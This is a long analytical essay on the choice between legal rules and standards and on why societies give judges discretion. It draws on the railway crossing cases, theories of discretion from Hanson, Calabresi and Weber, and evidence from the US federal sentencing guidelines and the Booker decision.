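A careful legislature writing a rule can draw finer distinctions than a hurried court applying a standard. Tax codes are rules, and they take account of far more than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. People who say that standards are more finely tuned usually have in mind a court that considers everything and a legislature that picks one number. But adjudicators have limited time. Kaplow observes that in an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, the parties won't commission many expert studies and the court won't consider every possibility. A court applying a standard can therefore let off a dangerous driver or punish a safe one, just as a court enforcing a speed limit can.

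In Kaplow's analysis, a law's wording matters less than what people know about it in advance. If everybody knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a list of banned chemicals. Similarly, Korobkin argues that a speed limit of 65 becomes more like a standard as judges excuse more drivers for unpredictable reasons.

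Extra distinctions make a law cost more to write and apply, and they improve people's behaviour only if people learn them. Kaplow uses the example of complicated rules about which roads trucks may use to carry dangerous substances. Most drivers will ignore these rules, which does no harm because they never carry such substances, and the firms that do will find the rules worth studying. So it isn't necessarily a bad sign if hardly anyone knows what a rule requires, or if the few who do have spent a lot to find out. It is more worrying when the facts are hard to prove in court, because the state then has to pay to establish them in case after case, including those where the extra distinction didn't change what anyone did.

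Kaplow's separation is very useful but incomplete. A legislature can write into a rule any distinction it has thought of, but because of Hart's handicaps, it will not think of them all. A court that decides afterwards can at least see the child and the toy car. Standards therefore keep some advantage in cases nobody foresaw, provided the court has time to notice what is unusual about them.

### Two trucks at railway crossings

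Two United States Supreme Court decisions show how a rule can go wrong even where cases are common. Nathan Goodman was driving a truck towards a railway crossing he knew well. It was daylight, but a railway building 243 feet up the line hid whatever was beyond it until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles per hour. A train going at least 60, fast enough to cover 243 feet in less than three seconds, hit the truck and killed him.

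Goodman's widow sued the railway and won before a jury. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment in *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927) because it held Goodman responsible for his own death. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver "must stop for the train not the train stop for him". He added that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle, though stopping and looking will usually be enough. The Court also held that where a "standard of conduct" is clear, courts should lay it down rather than leave the question of care to a jury. In the terms used here, that is a rule, at least for drivers after 1927, though the Court settled the content of the law for Goodman only after his death.

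Holmes had wanted judges to do this since at least *The Common Law* (1881), where he argued that judges who watch juries answer the same question repeatedly should eventually be able to turn the answers into rules. The break-even formula supports him here. Solomon describes crossing accidents as perhaps the most common type of injury claim in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the cost of working out a good rule could be spread over many cases.

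John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, drove his truck over a railway crossing to fetch a load of ice. Boxcars on a side track blocked his view. According to a case note in the Michigan Law Review, *Torts*, he stopped ten or fifteen feet from the side track and, without getting out, looked and listened as well as the boxcars allowed. He then drove onto the main track, where a train hit and injured him. The trial judge directed a verdict for the railway without letting the jury decide, and the court of appeals affirmed it, relying on Goodman's case.

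The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1934, in an opinion by Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had taken Holmes's seat. Getting out would not have helped Pokora much, because what he saw might have been out of date by the time he climbed back in and drove forward. If that took ten seconds, a train at 60 miles per hour would have travelled 880 feet. New judges don't fully explain the change, since five of the nine justices listed in Ballotpedia's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co. (1934)* had also taken part in Goodman's case.

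Cardozo accepted that courts may make rules about careful conduct, but he said that they must take them from "the facts of life", and only where a breach is so obviously negligent that no rational and candid person could think otherwise. This severe test lets judges make rules mainly for cases in which nearly every jury would have agreed anyway. Such rules can save the cost of some trials, but they can hardly ever settle a question on which reasonable people differ.

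Lawyers usually treat Pokora's case as proof that juries must decide what counts as reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, adopted this view in 2010, referring to an "ethics of particularism". Solomon argues that Holmes's position was more plausible than scholars assume. Holmes may just have picked a bad rule. The justices may also have disliked the law of contributory negligence, which barred injured people from recovering anything if they had been even slightly careless. A rule that found drivers careless as a matter of law was especially harsh when combined with it.

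A bad rule is a reason to write a better rule. If the law had required drivers only to stop, look and listen, Pokora would have complied and the jury could have heard his case. Courts make rules about reasonableness in other fields too. American antitrust law forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, for example, but judges treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable.

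A court-made rule, though, would probably not have changed how people drove. In 1922 the American Railway Association began a campaign with the slogan "Cross Crossings Cautiously", and Solomon recounts that railways handed out hundreds of thousands of leaflets and enlisted the Boy Scouts. Several states passed laws requiring drivers to stop at crossings, and railway journals complained that drivers ignored them. One railway's representative had told Congress in 1914 that the public thought the stop, look and listen rule was "made merely for the purpose of using paint on a sign". The railways wanted to blame drivers, so their complaints deserve some suspicion. But if drivers ignored a sign at the crossing, few of them can have known what Justice Holmes had written. His rule probably had more effect on who paid for accidents than on how many there were.

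### Evading a bright line

A clear rule also helps people who want to get around it. If a law lists banned drugs by their chemical structure, a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and sell something equally dangerous that isn't on the list. Congress responded in 1986 with a law against drugs "substantially similar" to the listed ones. That phrase is a standard, so lawmakers don't have to ban each new molecule separately.

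Evasion therefore raises the cost of a rule, because lawmakers have to keep revising it, and lowers its benefit, because the harm continues in a slightly different form. Kaplow notes that evasion can also make a complicated rule cheaper than a simple one. Taxpayers devise elaborate schemes to avoid simple tax laws, and if a more detailed law stops the schemes, they may spend less in total on lawyers and contrived transactions.

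Standards are harder to evade than rules because people can't tell exactly where the line is, but this also makes them harder to obey. A chemist who wants to stay within the law may not know whether a new compound is "substantially similar" to a banned one. Stanko made much the same complaint about his speed. Lawmakers often compromise by writing a rule for the cases they know about and keeping a standard for the rest. Montana's present traffic code, for example, sets a limit of 80 and, below that, requires drivers to keep to a prudent speed.

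### Arguments in matching pairs

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, collected the arguments on both sides in *Problems with Rules* (1995). Rules save officials from having to think through every case, and they let people plan. They stop officials from considering irrelevant things, such as whether they like the person in front of them, and help them resist pressure. They also spare people the humiliation of begging an official for a favour. But rules are over- and under-inclusive, go out of date and invite evasion. Officials who dislike the results may also quietly bend the rules, so they still exercise discretion, but out of sight. Sunstein concluded that neither form is better in general, and that the choice depends on the setting and on how much one can trust the people who would write the rules or decide the cases.

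Kennedy had already noticed that such arguments tend to come in opposing pairs. Pierre Schlag, another American legal scholar, made this the theme of *Rules and Standards* (1985), which opens with the two railway crossings. A lawyer can argue that a clear line deters people because they know exactly where it is, or that it encourages them to go right up to it. A lawyer can also argue that a vague standard deters people because they keep a safe distance, or that it fails to because they expect to talk their way out. Anyone who has learned the pairs can defend either form of any law. Schlag concluded that the arguments cannot settle the choice between rules and standards.

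Kennedy suspected that the choice between rules and standards depends on deeper values. He associated rules with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests up to a known limit, and standards with altruism, the view that people owe each other some sharing and sacrifice. Goodman's case fits this rather well, since Holmes made the driver responsible for his own safety. State pensions fit poorly because they redistribute a great deal of money through fixed rules about age and contributions.

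Schlag's objection is a good one against anyone who only lists the advantages of rules. It is weaker against Kaplow, because two opposite arguments can both be true while one matters more. Predictability, for example, matters more when 5,000 people a year face the same question than when five do. Researchers could also measure whether a clear line makes people more or less careful.

But the break-even formula won't always be enough, because it compares only dollar amounts. The choice at the railway crossing was partly about whether a widow or a railway should bear a loss. Someone has to decide how much a wrongly refused claim matters compared with a wrongly granted one, and how much it is worth to spare people from begging. Lawmakers who agreed on every cost in the table could still disagree about this, so the choice between a rule and a standard can itself be political.

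### What costs can and cannot explain

A society in which nobody valued discretion would still have plenty of it. It would write rules for taxes and parking, but use standards for rare disputes, disputes that vary a lot, and fields that change quickly. So a law's vagueness is no evidence that anybody wanted it to be vague.

The cost explanation's prediction about technology also needs a small correction, because the effect depends on which cost falls. Cheaper drafting should reduce discretion. If the rule in the example cost $200,000 to make instead of $1,000,000, it would break even at 56 cases. But if the rule still cost $1,000,000 and each case decided under the standard cost $300 instead of $2,000, the rule would need 9,000 cases to break even. AI could lower both costs, so it might make discretion either rarer or more common.

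Kaplow mainly analyzes which form lawmakers ought to prefer, but they may not choose the one that is cheapest overall. A legislature pays to make the law, while litigants and courts pay most of the cost of applying it. With 5,000 cases, the standard in the example costs $8,100,000 more than the rule in total but saves the legislature $900,000. A legislature that looked only at its own budget and time would choose the standard. By Kaplow's measure, this would leave the country with too much discretion, even if no legislator or voter valued discretion for its own sake.

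Some standards are harder to explain by cost of any kind. American states used to have a custody rule that was cheap to apply, under which mothers usually got custody of young children. Most states replaced it with the best interests of the child, although custody disputes are common and the new standard is expensive to apply. They did so largely because they came to think the old rule was unfair to fathers and sometimes bad for children. One could still argue that these families differ too much for any affordable rule to be accurate enough. But the savings from leaving the law vague cannot explain why American injury law mostly has each jury decide afresh whether conduct was careful. When the same question keeps coming up, courts could let the answers build up into rules, as Holmes wanted, at little extra cost.

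## Why might a society want its judges to have discretion?

American states that replaced a custody rule that was cheap to apply with a more expensive standard presumably valued something the standard offered. Writers' explanations of what people get from discretion range from favouritism to mercy. They also disagree about who should want discretion, so some of their explanations can be checked.

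### Expecting favours

In *Who Likes Simple Rules?*, Robin Hanson suspects that most people think they are unusually clever, likeable and well connected. Officials who are free to choose tend to favour such people, so most people expect to gain from discretion. They also want others to see them as the kind of person officials favour. Anyone who insists on a neutral procedure seems to admit they have no influence, so people may publicly support discretion even if they doubt it will help them.

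If Hanson is right, people who expect good treatment should support discretion more than people who expect bad treatment. Support should also be lower in a secret ballot than in conversation, where people can try to impress others.

In May 2019 Hanson ran a Twitter poll about police who have discretion over whom to arrest. He asked whether police would, on average, use that discretion to arrest those who do more harm to society, and whether the respondent would tend to benefit.

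| | Expected police to favour them | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected a benefit to society** | 49% | 10% | 59% |
| **Did not** | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| **Total** | 77% | 23% | 100% |

The 28% who expected discretion to benefit them but not society are the best evidence for Hanson's account. But 59% thought the police would mostly arrest the right people, which is a reason to support discretion that has nothing to do with favours. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who follow an economist on Twitter don't represent the public, though they may have been right about how police treat people like them. The poll didn't ask whether they wanted the police to have discretion, and someone who expected to benefit at society's expense might have strongly disapproved of it.

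People can also expect to gain from discretion without having a high opinion of themselves. When police ignore the first five miles per hour over the limit, nearly every driver is better off than under strict enforcement.

One of Hanson's own puzzles is hard to explain by favouritism. People will often accept either of two policies if it applies to everyone, but object strongly if someone assigns the two at random to find out which works better. They can't win favours from a random assignment or from a fixed policy, so the hope of favours gives them no reason to prefer one to the other.

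### Reasons to leave criteria unstated

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Hanson that people do resist clear rules, but mainly for other reasons. One is that people game explicit criteria. If six papers earned tenure, for example, professors would split one good paper into three where they could. Someone with this worry doubts the available rules, but may not value discretion for its own sake.

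Discretion can also protect officials from blame. Whoever writes a rule has to state its trade-offs, and people blame whoever states them. In 1973, Ford produced a calculation that weighed deaths against the cost of safer fuel systems. It covered all cars sold in the United States and used a value for a life supplied by a federal agency, and Ford did not rely on it when deciding against a stronger tank for the Pinto. But the figure was on paper, and people have held it against the company ever since. Many remember the Pinto, misleadingly, as the car whose maker worked out that paying for deaths would cost less than a safer fuel tank. An official who has seen this happen might sensibly prefer to decide case by case and leave the trade-off unstated.

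Decision-makers may also want to consider things they cannot admit to considering. A college that favours the children of donors would find it awkward to publish a formula with a term for donations. If it says it looks at the whole applicant, nobody outside can tell how much the money counted. Discretion of this kind is probably most common where honest criteria would be illegal or embarrassing, and its defenders are probably mostly the people who make the decisions.

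Mowshowitz's last two reasons are power and expropriation. An official who can say yes or no has something to trade, which a rule that settles every case would take away. This power can be useful, as when a prosecutor persuades a frightened witness to talk by offering to drop a charge, but it can also just make insiders richer. Hanson cites a study in which auctioned land leases brought in 67% more money up front than informally negotiated ones and were 44% more productive. The public loses a good deal when officials negotiate leases on public land instead of auctioning them. If officials and their friends are keeping negotiation in place, it would be odd to call it the society's preference.

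Mowshowitz also suspects that discretion and harsh punishment encourage each other, because both give officials power. An official who starts from a severe penalty can present every reduction as a kindness. Citizens also have more reason to want discretion when penalties are severe. Drivers didn't need a merciful judge when Montana's speeding fine was $5, but a person facing ten years for a small theft does. If this is right, legislatures could remove some of the demand for discretion by making penalties milder.

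### Choices nobody wants to state

Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, had developed the idea about blame much further in *Tragic Choices* (1978), written with Philip Bobbitt. His later parable, recounted in *Guido Calabresi and American Legal Theory* (Hackney, 2014), shows the problem. An evil deity offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in exchange for a thousand people a year, picked at random, to die horribly. Most people would refuse, yet they accept cars on similar terms. They want to believe that life is priceless, but there are limits to what they will give up to save one.

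A society can avoid this question until it has to decide who will get something scarce that keeps people alive. Every open method of deciding then offends somebody. A market lets the rich buy survival. A lottery ignores everything about the people in it, and *Tragic Choices* warns that it makes the losers feel "helpless and depersonalized", although *Choices both tragic and gay* (Boyle, 2008) points out that the book offers no evidence for this. A political body that must explain its decisions has to say whose life matters more. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book concludes that societies mix these methods and keep changing them, because each reform offends some value and prompts the next one.

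Juries can spare a political body from openly putting different values on people's lives. A different group of ordinary citizens decides each case and gives no reasons. Calabresi and Bobbitt called such bodies "aresponsible" because they answer to no one for their decisions. Suppose one jury awards a widow $2 million for her husband's death and another jury awards a different widow $500,000. The state enforces both awards without declaring that one man was worth four times as much as the other. A published table of damages that produced the same two figures would be much harder to defend.

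A committee in Seattle shows what can go wrong when the criterion for a decision becomes public. In 1962 the city's new artificial kidney centre could not treat everyone who needed dialysis, so it asked a committee of medical staff and community leaders to choose the patients. The committee agreed to choose mainly by "social worth", meaning each patient's likely contribution to society. Critics called the committee the "God panel" and condemned the practice as discriminatory. Any committee with too few machines would have had to let some patients die, but this one had a criterion that people could read and object to.

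Governments sometimes write down who is to live, although Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory implies that they would avoid doing so. *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care* reports that by 2016 at least 18 American states had guidelines on who would and would not get lifesaving resources in a severe pandemic, though ethical and legal controversies arguably limited their use. Most proposals during the pandemic itself ranked patients by how many lives or years of life treatment would save, and avoided judging the quality of those lives. This suggests a narrower version of the theory, in which people can bear to rank lives openly by some criteria, such as chance of survival, but not by others, such as social worth.

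Closed committees have also survived. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* describes a medical article that likens today's kidney transplant committees to the one in Seattle. The article argues that patients should be able to sit in when a committee discusses them. This would make the committee's reasoning more visible without replacing its judgement with a formula.

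It is hard to find direct evidence that a society chose discretion to hide its values from itself, since no legislator would announce this as the purpose of a bill. Evidence is easier to find when legislators were hiding something from others. A Massachusetts statute of 1672 gave juries the final say in politically sensitive disputes, and the juries reached their verdicts behind closed doors and gave no explanation. The legal historian Nelson concludes that the colony's legislature thereby hid much of its political decision-making from royal officials, who were trying to bring the colony under control. The legislature chose juries because they gave no reasons, but its aim was to conceal decisions from the Crown, and the legislators presumably knew their own values.

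### Taking responsibility

Sherman Clark argues in *The courage of our convictions* (1999) that criminal juries have almost the opposite purpose, which is to make a community take responsibility for its judgements of blame. Somebody has to decide that a neighbour deserves prison. Clark thinks it would be cowardly to arrange matters so that nobody felt responsible for that decision, so citizens should take turns making it. He would require unanimous verdicts, so that no juror could hide behind the others, and tell jurors what punishment would follow a conviction.

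American practice partly supports each side. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the prosecutor had encouraged the jurors to think that the real responsibility lay with the court that would review their decision. That fits Clark's account. But outside capital cases, courts usually do not tell jurors what the punishment will be, which is strange if the purpose is to make them face what they are doing.

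In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that Belgium had denied a man named Taxquet a fair trial, because the jury that convicted him had given too little explanation for its verdict. The court's Grand Chamber upheld the decision in 2010, but said that juries need not give reasons as long as other protections are in place. Within that limit, European countries may choose whether their juries explain their verdicts.

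Clark and Calabresi can both be right, but about different people. A juror may feel responsible for a verdict while the voters who delegated the decision to a jury do not. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, treats delegation as one of the ordinary ways people lighten the burden of such choices, and argues that machines could sometimes take on that burden with fewer drawbacks.

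### Weber's account of who wants what

In work published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber attributed discretion to the interests of particular groups. He called legal thought *formally* rational when adjudicators apply general rules and consider only the facts that those rules make relevant, and *substantively* rational when ethics, usefulness or policy also influence the decision. Suppose a worker signs a contract that allows dismissal without notice, and his employer dismisses him the week his child falls ill. A judge applying formal justice would uphold the dismissal because the worker signed the contract. A judge seeking substantive justice would also ask whether he had been in any position to refuse its terms.

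Weber expected this second kind of justice to fail in practice. People disagree about what is just, so judges who tried to do justice would end up weighing the values anew in each case. He called this irrational, meaning that no general rule governed the result.

Kennedy, in *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality* (2004), describes the groups that Weber thought wanted judges to have discretion. Some social classes demanded substantive justice because formal equality had done little for them. Business people wanted courts to enforce good faith as honest traders understood it. Laypeople wanted justice they could follow without a lawyer. Rulers wanted law that served their purposes, whether they were democrats trying to satisfy the masses or autocrats trying to keep power. Lawyers wanted to be seen as members of a learned profession, and someone who mechanically applies a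 code looks more like a clerk.

Weber and Hanson disagree about who is likely to want discretion. Hanson expects confident and well-connected people to support it, and thinks that those who ask for neutral rules are usually people who cannot win favours. Weber saw the demand for substantive justice coming partly from people at the bottom of society, for whom neutral rules had worked badly. A survey of people's incomes, connections and experience of the courts could help show which pattern is more common. Both may well exist, with the poor wanting discretion over contracts and debts, and the rich wanting it over their tax returns and their children's college applications.

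Weber's suspicion of lawyers is plausible but hard to test, because lawyers can prosper under either kind of law. Tax lawyers, for example, make a very good living from formal rules. The suspicion also doesn't answer the lawyers' arguments. Weber's opponents had said that judges who claimed to deduce their decisions from a complete code were really filling its gaps with their own politics. Kennedy complains that Weber never seriously addressed this and mostly repeated that the alternatives were irrational.

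### Mercy, knowledge and the jury

People may also want discretion for the usual reason, that it leads to better decisions. A legislature could write an exception for children like the hungry boy who stole bread and milk, but it could not write one for every pitiable case. Some people also think mercy is worth less when a rule requires it. Econlib quotes Hunter Baker, a professor, as saying that prosecutors have great discretion so that they can avoid manifest injustice in specific cases.

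If this account is right, people who want discretion for the sake of mercy should want officials to use it for strangers as readily as for themselves, and should object when they learn that officials use it only for their friends. They should also care that somebody looked at the case individually, so they might prefer a judge even when a rule would reach the same result.

Barry Lam's case for discretion in *Fewer Rules, Better People* depends more on officials' local knowledge than on mercy. More detailed rules are a poor substitute for that knowledge, because people have to understand them. Kevin Corcoran explains in an Econlib review that a rulebook twice as long may be somewhat clearer, but not twice as clear, and one a thousand times longer gives worse guidance than a short one.

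Corcoran gives the example of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wanted patients at a psychiatric hospital to sign consent forms for a study. The ethics board required them to sign in pen, but the hospital did not let patients have pens in case they hurt themselves. When Alexander proposed pencils, the board replied that patients could not have pens and must sign in pen. A clerk with a little discretion could have resolved the problem quickly.

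The engineer Hans Monderman removed the traffic lights from a junction in the Dutch town of Drachten that handled 22,000 cars a day, and turned it into a roundabout. Crashes fell from 36 in the four years before the redesign to two in the two years after it, or from nine a year to one. Monderman thought drivers took more care when they had no signals to follow. But roundabouts also slow cars down, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from drivers using their own judgement.

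Lam accepts that officials can abuse discretion, and wants ethics boards to review how they use it. Corcoran asks what would stop these boards from becoming rigid about rules themselves, like a board that insists on pens. This is a good question, because anyone who reviews thousands of decisions will be tempted to write down what counts as a good one.

Senior officials can also use their own discretion in ways that take it away from the people under them. Voters elected Chesa Boudin district attorney of San Francisco in 2019 and recalled him in 2022. Critics accused him of declining to enforce whole categories of law. Brooke Jenkins, a prosecutor who had left his office and joined the recall campaign, complained that he had removed prosecutors' discretion completely. A blanket policy of leniency is a rule, and it gives the prosecutor handling a case no more freedom than a blanket policy of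 severity would.

Juries are supposed to bring the judgement of a whole community to a case. According to Solomon and Agor's *Introduction* (2014), the legal scholar Robert Burns sees the jury as a political institution, because jurors weigh political, moral and legal values against each other and may place their common sense above the "law of rules". In a criminal trial, they can acquit a defendant they know is guilty, which lawyers call *nullification*. Clark thinks that jurors have a duty to convict when the evidence warrants it, but that society should accept the risk of nullification to have juries that take responsibility.

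If people want juries for this reason, it matters whether twelve people can represent a community. In a study of damages, Hans calls jury awards "admittedly imperfect mirrors" of what the community feels. Solomon is more doubtful, and draws on psychology to question whether jurors given only a vague standard are good at identifying social norms. Solomon would have courts presume that conduct was careful or careless based on statutes, regulations, custom and the market. Someone who wants verdicts to reflect community values and accepts this evidence should want more rules.

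### Who benefits from discretion

The main objection to giving judges discretion is that powerful people get most of the mercy. Officials can give anyone the benefit of the doubt, but will find it easier to give it to someone with a familiar accent and a good lawyer. Mowshowitz adds that jobs with discretion attract people who want to abuse power over others.

Weber had made a similar point about class. He doubted that workers could count on gaining from informal justice, given how continental judges were recruited and trained. He thought that English justices of the peace had used their wide latitude to keep the rural poor down.

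Juries have the same weakness when the community is unjust. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who helped slaves escape. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old black boy. The men soon described the killing to a magazine for money. Both kinds of jury put their own moral judgement above the law. Anyone who defends this power because it protected people who helped slaves escape has to accept that juries will also use it to acquit murderers.

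Rules do not remove this problem, because powerful people also write the rules. Trubek's *Complexity and Contradiction in the Legal Order* quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who studied the laws with which England's eighteenth-century rulers protected their property. Thompson concluded that law was a "superb instrument" for those rulers, who used it to define property in their own favour, but that the forms of law also repeatedly restrained them. A landowner who took a poor man to court had to prove his case and sometimes lost.

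The restraint is real but limited. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that the "haves" come out ahead in court even when the rules are neutral, partly because they go to court often and have the resources to plan for it. Ewick and Silbey, in *Common Knowledge and Ideological Critique*, consider whether most people already know this. If so, this may explain why people with good reason to fear discretion do not always campaign for rules. Mowshowitz discusses a similar suggestion from the writer Sarah Constantin that people might prefer a simple, fair rule to arbitrary decisions, but expect officials to apply any such rule to them and ignore it for the powerful. Someone who believes that gives up very little by leaving officials free to show mercy. Support for fixed rules should then be strongest where people trust officials to follow them, although discretion is also likely to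 do the least harm there.

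## What happened when legislatures replaced discretion with formulas?

Several times in the last century, American lawmakers replaced case-by-case decisions by judges or juries with a formula. The results are some of the best evidence on whether discretion exists because it is unavoidable, because rules cost too much, or because people prefer it.

The most ambitious formula governed prison sentences in the federal courts. In the early 1970s a federal judge could give almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and higher courts rarely interfered. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, wrote in 1973 that such powers were "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that professed devotion to the rule of law. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes Frankel as perhaps the most influential critic of the old system.

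### Fifty judges and the same files

Frankel also chaired the group that organised an experiment on the subject. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports that 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read up to thirty files on convicted offenders and wrote down the sentence they would give each offender. Twenty of the files were real, with the names changed, and were chosen to be typical of the courts' work.

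In one case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave at least 15 years and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few eccentric judges can't account for the range. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender at all.

Judges might take more care over a person standing in front of them than over a file. A parole board also decided when prisoners were released, and it tended to even out differences between sentences. In the case with the 3-year and 20-year sentences, the offender would have become eligible for parole after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest, which is still a large difference to depend on the choice of judge.

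Partridge and Eldridge also found that nearly all the judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others, with no obvious pattern. Comparing judges' average sentences can therefore miss disparity. Suppose one judge gives every drug dealer ten years and every embezzler probation, and another does the reverse. If each sees as many dealers as embezzlers, their averages will be identical, even though every defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

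### A table with 258 boxes

Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Its main sponsors were Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican. Liberals were mostly worried about unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought judges were too lenient. The Act abolished parole for new offenders and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Congress's choice to limit judicial discretion is evidence against the view that societies generally prefer it.

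Under the guidelines, a judge first works out an offence level from 1 to 43. Each crime has a starting level. Facts such as the amount stolen can raise it, and a guilty plea usually lowers it. The judge then adds up points for earlier sentences, which put the offender in one of six criminal history categories. The box where the level and the category meet gives a range in months. These rows and columns come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025):

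| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18** | 27–33 | 33–41 | 57–71 |
| **20** | 33–41 | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| **22** | 41–51 | 51–63 | 84–105 |
| **24** | 51–63 | 63–78 | 100–125 |

Malachi Moon Seals, for example, pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress and their families. Judge Tymkovich (2026), in *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals*, explains that the offence level was 20 and the criminal history category was I, which gave a range of 33 to 41 months. Under the original guidelines, a judge would normally have had to choose a sentence within that range. Judges could *depart* from it only if the prosecutor asked for leniency because the defendant had helped to prosecute somebody else, or if the case had features that the Commission had not adequately considered, which the Commission expected to be rare.

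Many judges opposed the mandatory guidelines. According to *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, over a hundred district courts struck down the Act before the Supreme Court upheld the Commission in 1989. In a 1996 survey, 73% of federal trial judges still thought mandatory guidelines were unnecessary.

Stephen Trott's criticism is harder to dismiss than that of judges who had lost power and could be expected to complain. In 1987, as a senior Justice Department official, he had urged the Commission to leave judges very little discretion. By 1994 he was an appeals court judge, with little sentencing power of his own to protect, and he wrote to the Commission that "the cure is worse than the disease".

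### Did judges become more alike?

Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so over enough cases the judges in a courthouse should get a similar mix of defendants. Anderson and colleagues could therefore treat differences in average sentences as differences between the judges. They compared the same judges before and after the guidelines. The average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 and about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

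The relative gap fell by about a third, but the gap in months fell by only a fifth, because sentences grew longer. These figures also leave out parole, so the real improvement was smaller if the parole board was already evening out sentences before 1987. The remaining gap does not show that judges were defying the guidelines. The top of a range was usually about 25% above the bottom, so two judges who both followed the guidelines could differ by more than 11%.

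Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, studied judges' general tendency to be harsher or more lenient than their colleagues. They found that the choice of judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95, as reported in Yang (2013), *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* Both percentages are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes, as any judge will give a bank robber more time than a petty thief. They also exclude the disagreements about particular cases that Partridge and Eldridge had found to account for most of the disparity between judges.

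### Booker

The Supreme Court ended the mandatory system in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing crack cocaine with intent to sell it. Based on the jury's findings and Booker's criminal record, the top of the sentencing range was 262 months, or just under 22 years. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to 30 years to life, and the judge imposed 30 years.

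The Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. *Implementing 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)(6) After Booker* (2006) explains that they required judges to increase sentences because of facts that no jury had found beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court could have kept the guidelines binding and made juries find those facts, but a different majority of the justices made the guidelines advisory instead.

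The Court's decision therefore does not show that American society tried mechanical sentencing and decided it preferred judges. The Court objected to how the system established facts, and a binding formula that used only facts found by juries would have met the objection. Congress had restricted judges' discretion still further before the Court stepped in (Ulmer and Light, 2011).

Congress could have written a new binding system after 2005. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the part of the decision that made the guidelines advisory, expected it to respond, but according to *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, it never did. Crime rates were low for most of the next twenty years, and politicians had lost interest in the subject. Congress's inaction was closer to inertia than to a choice, so polls on mandatory sentences are a better guide to what the public wants. In a 2010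 survey of trial judges, 75% thought the advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the mandatory ones.

### The gap widens again

Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more freedom. *Gall v. United States* required appeals courts to defer to sentences outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough v. United States* let judges reject a range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. The rule in Kimbrough's case treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Every judge had to apply this rule, so Anderson and colleagues would not have counted it as disparity, but mandatory guidelines can make judges impose the same sentence even when most of them think it is wrong.

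Yang linked several hundred thousand defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges, and again relied on random assignment. Defendants assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than about five in six colleagues) got an extra 2.6 months before Booker's case and an extra 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions.

If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. Yang's figures then imply an average gap of 2.9 months before the Booker decision and 6.0 months after 2007, compared with the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues estimated for 1986–87. The comparison is rough because the courts and methods differ, but the advisory system may well have undone any reduction in the gap that the mandatory one achieved, at least when measured in months.

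Judges differed widely in how they used their freedom, which an average like this doesn't show. Yang describes a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston. Some sentenced below the guideline range in about 16% of cases both before and after the guidelines became advisory, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%.

A Sentencing Commission report from 2019 also found that differences between judges had grown in most of the cities it covered, although they had shrunk in Oklahoma City. Law360 reported that the law professor Nora Demleitner questioned the Commission's conclusion. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. Judges' median sentences differed by more than five years in five courthouses and did not differ in seven. The largest gaps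 are probably exaggerated, because TRAC included judges with as few as 50 cases, some of whom would look harsh by chance alone.

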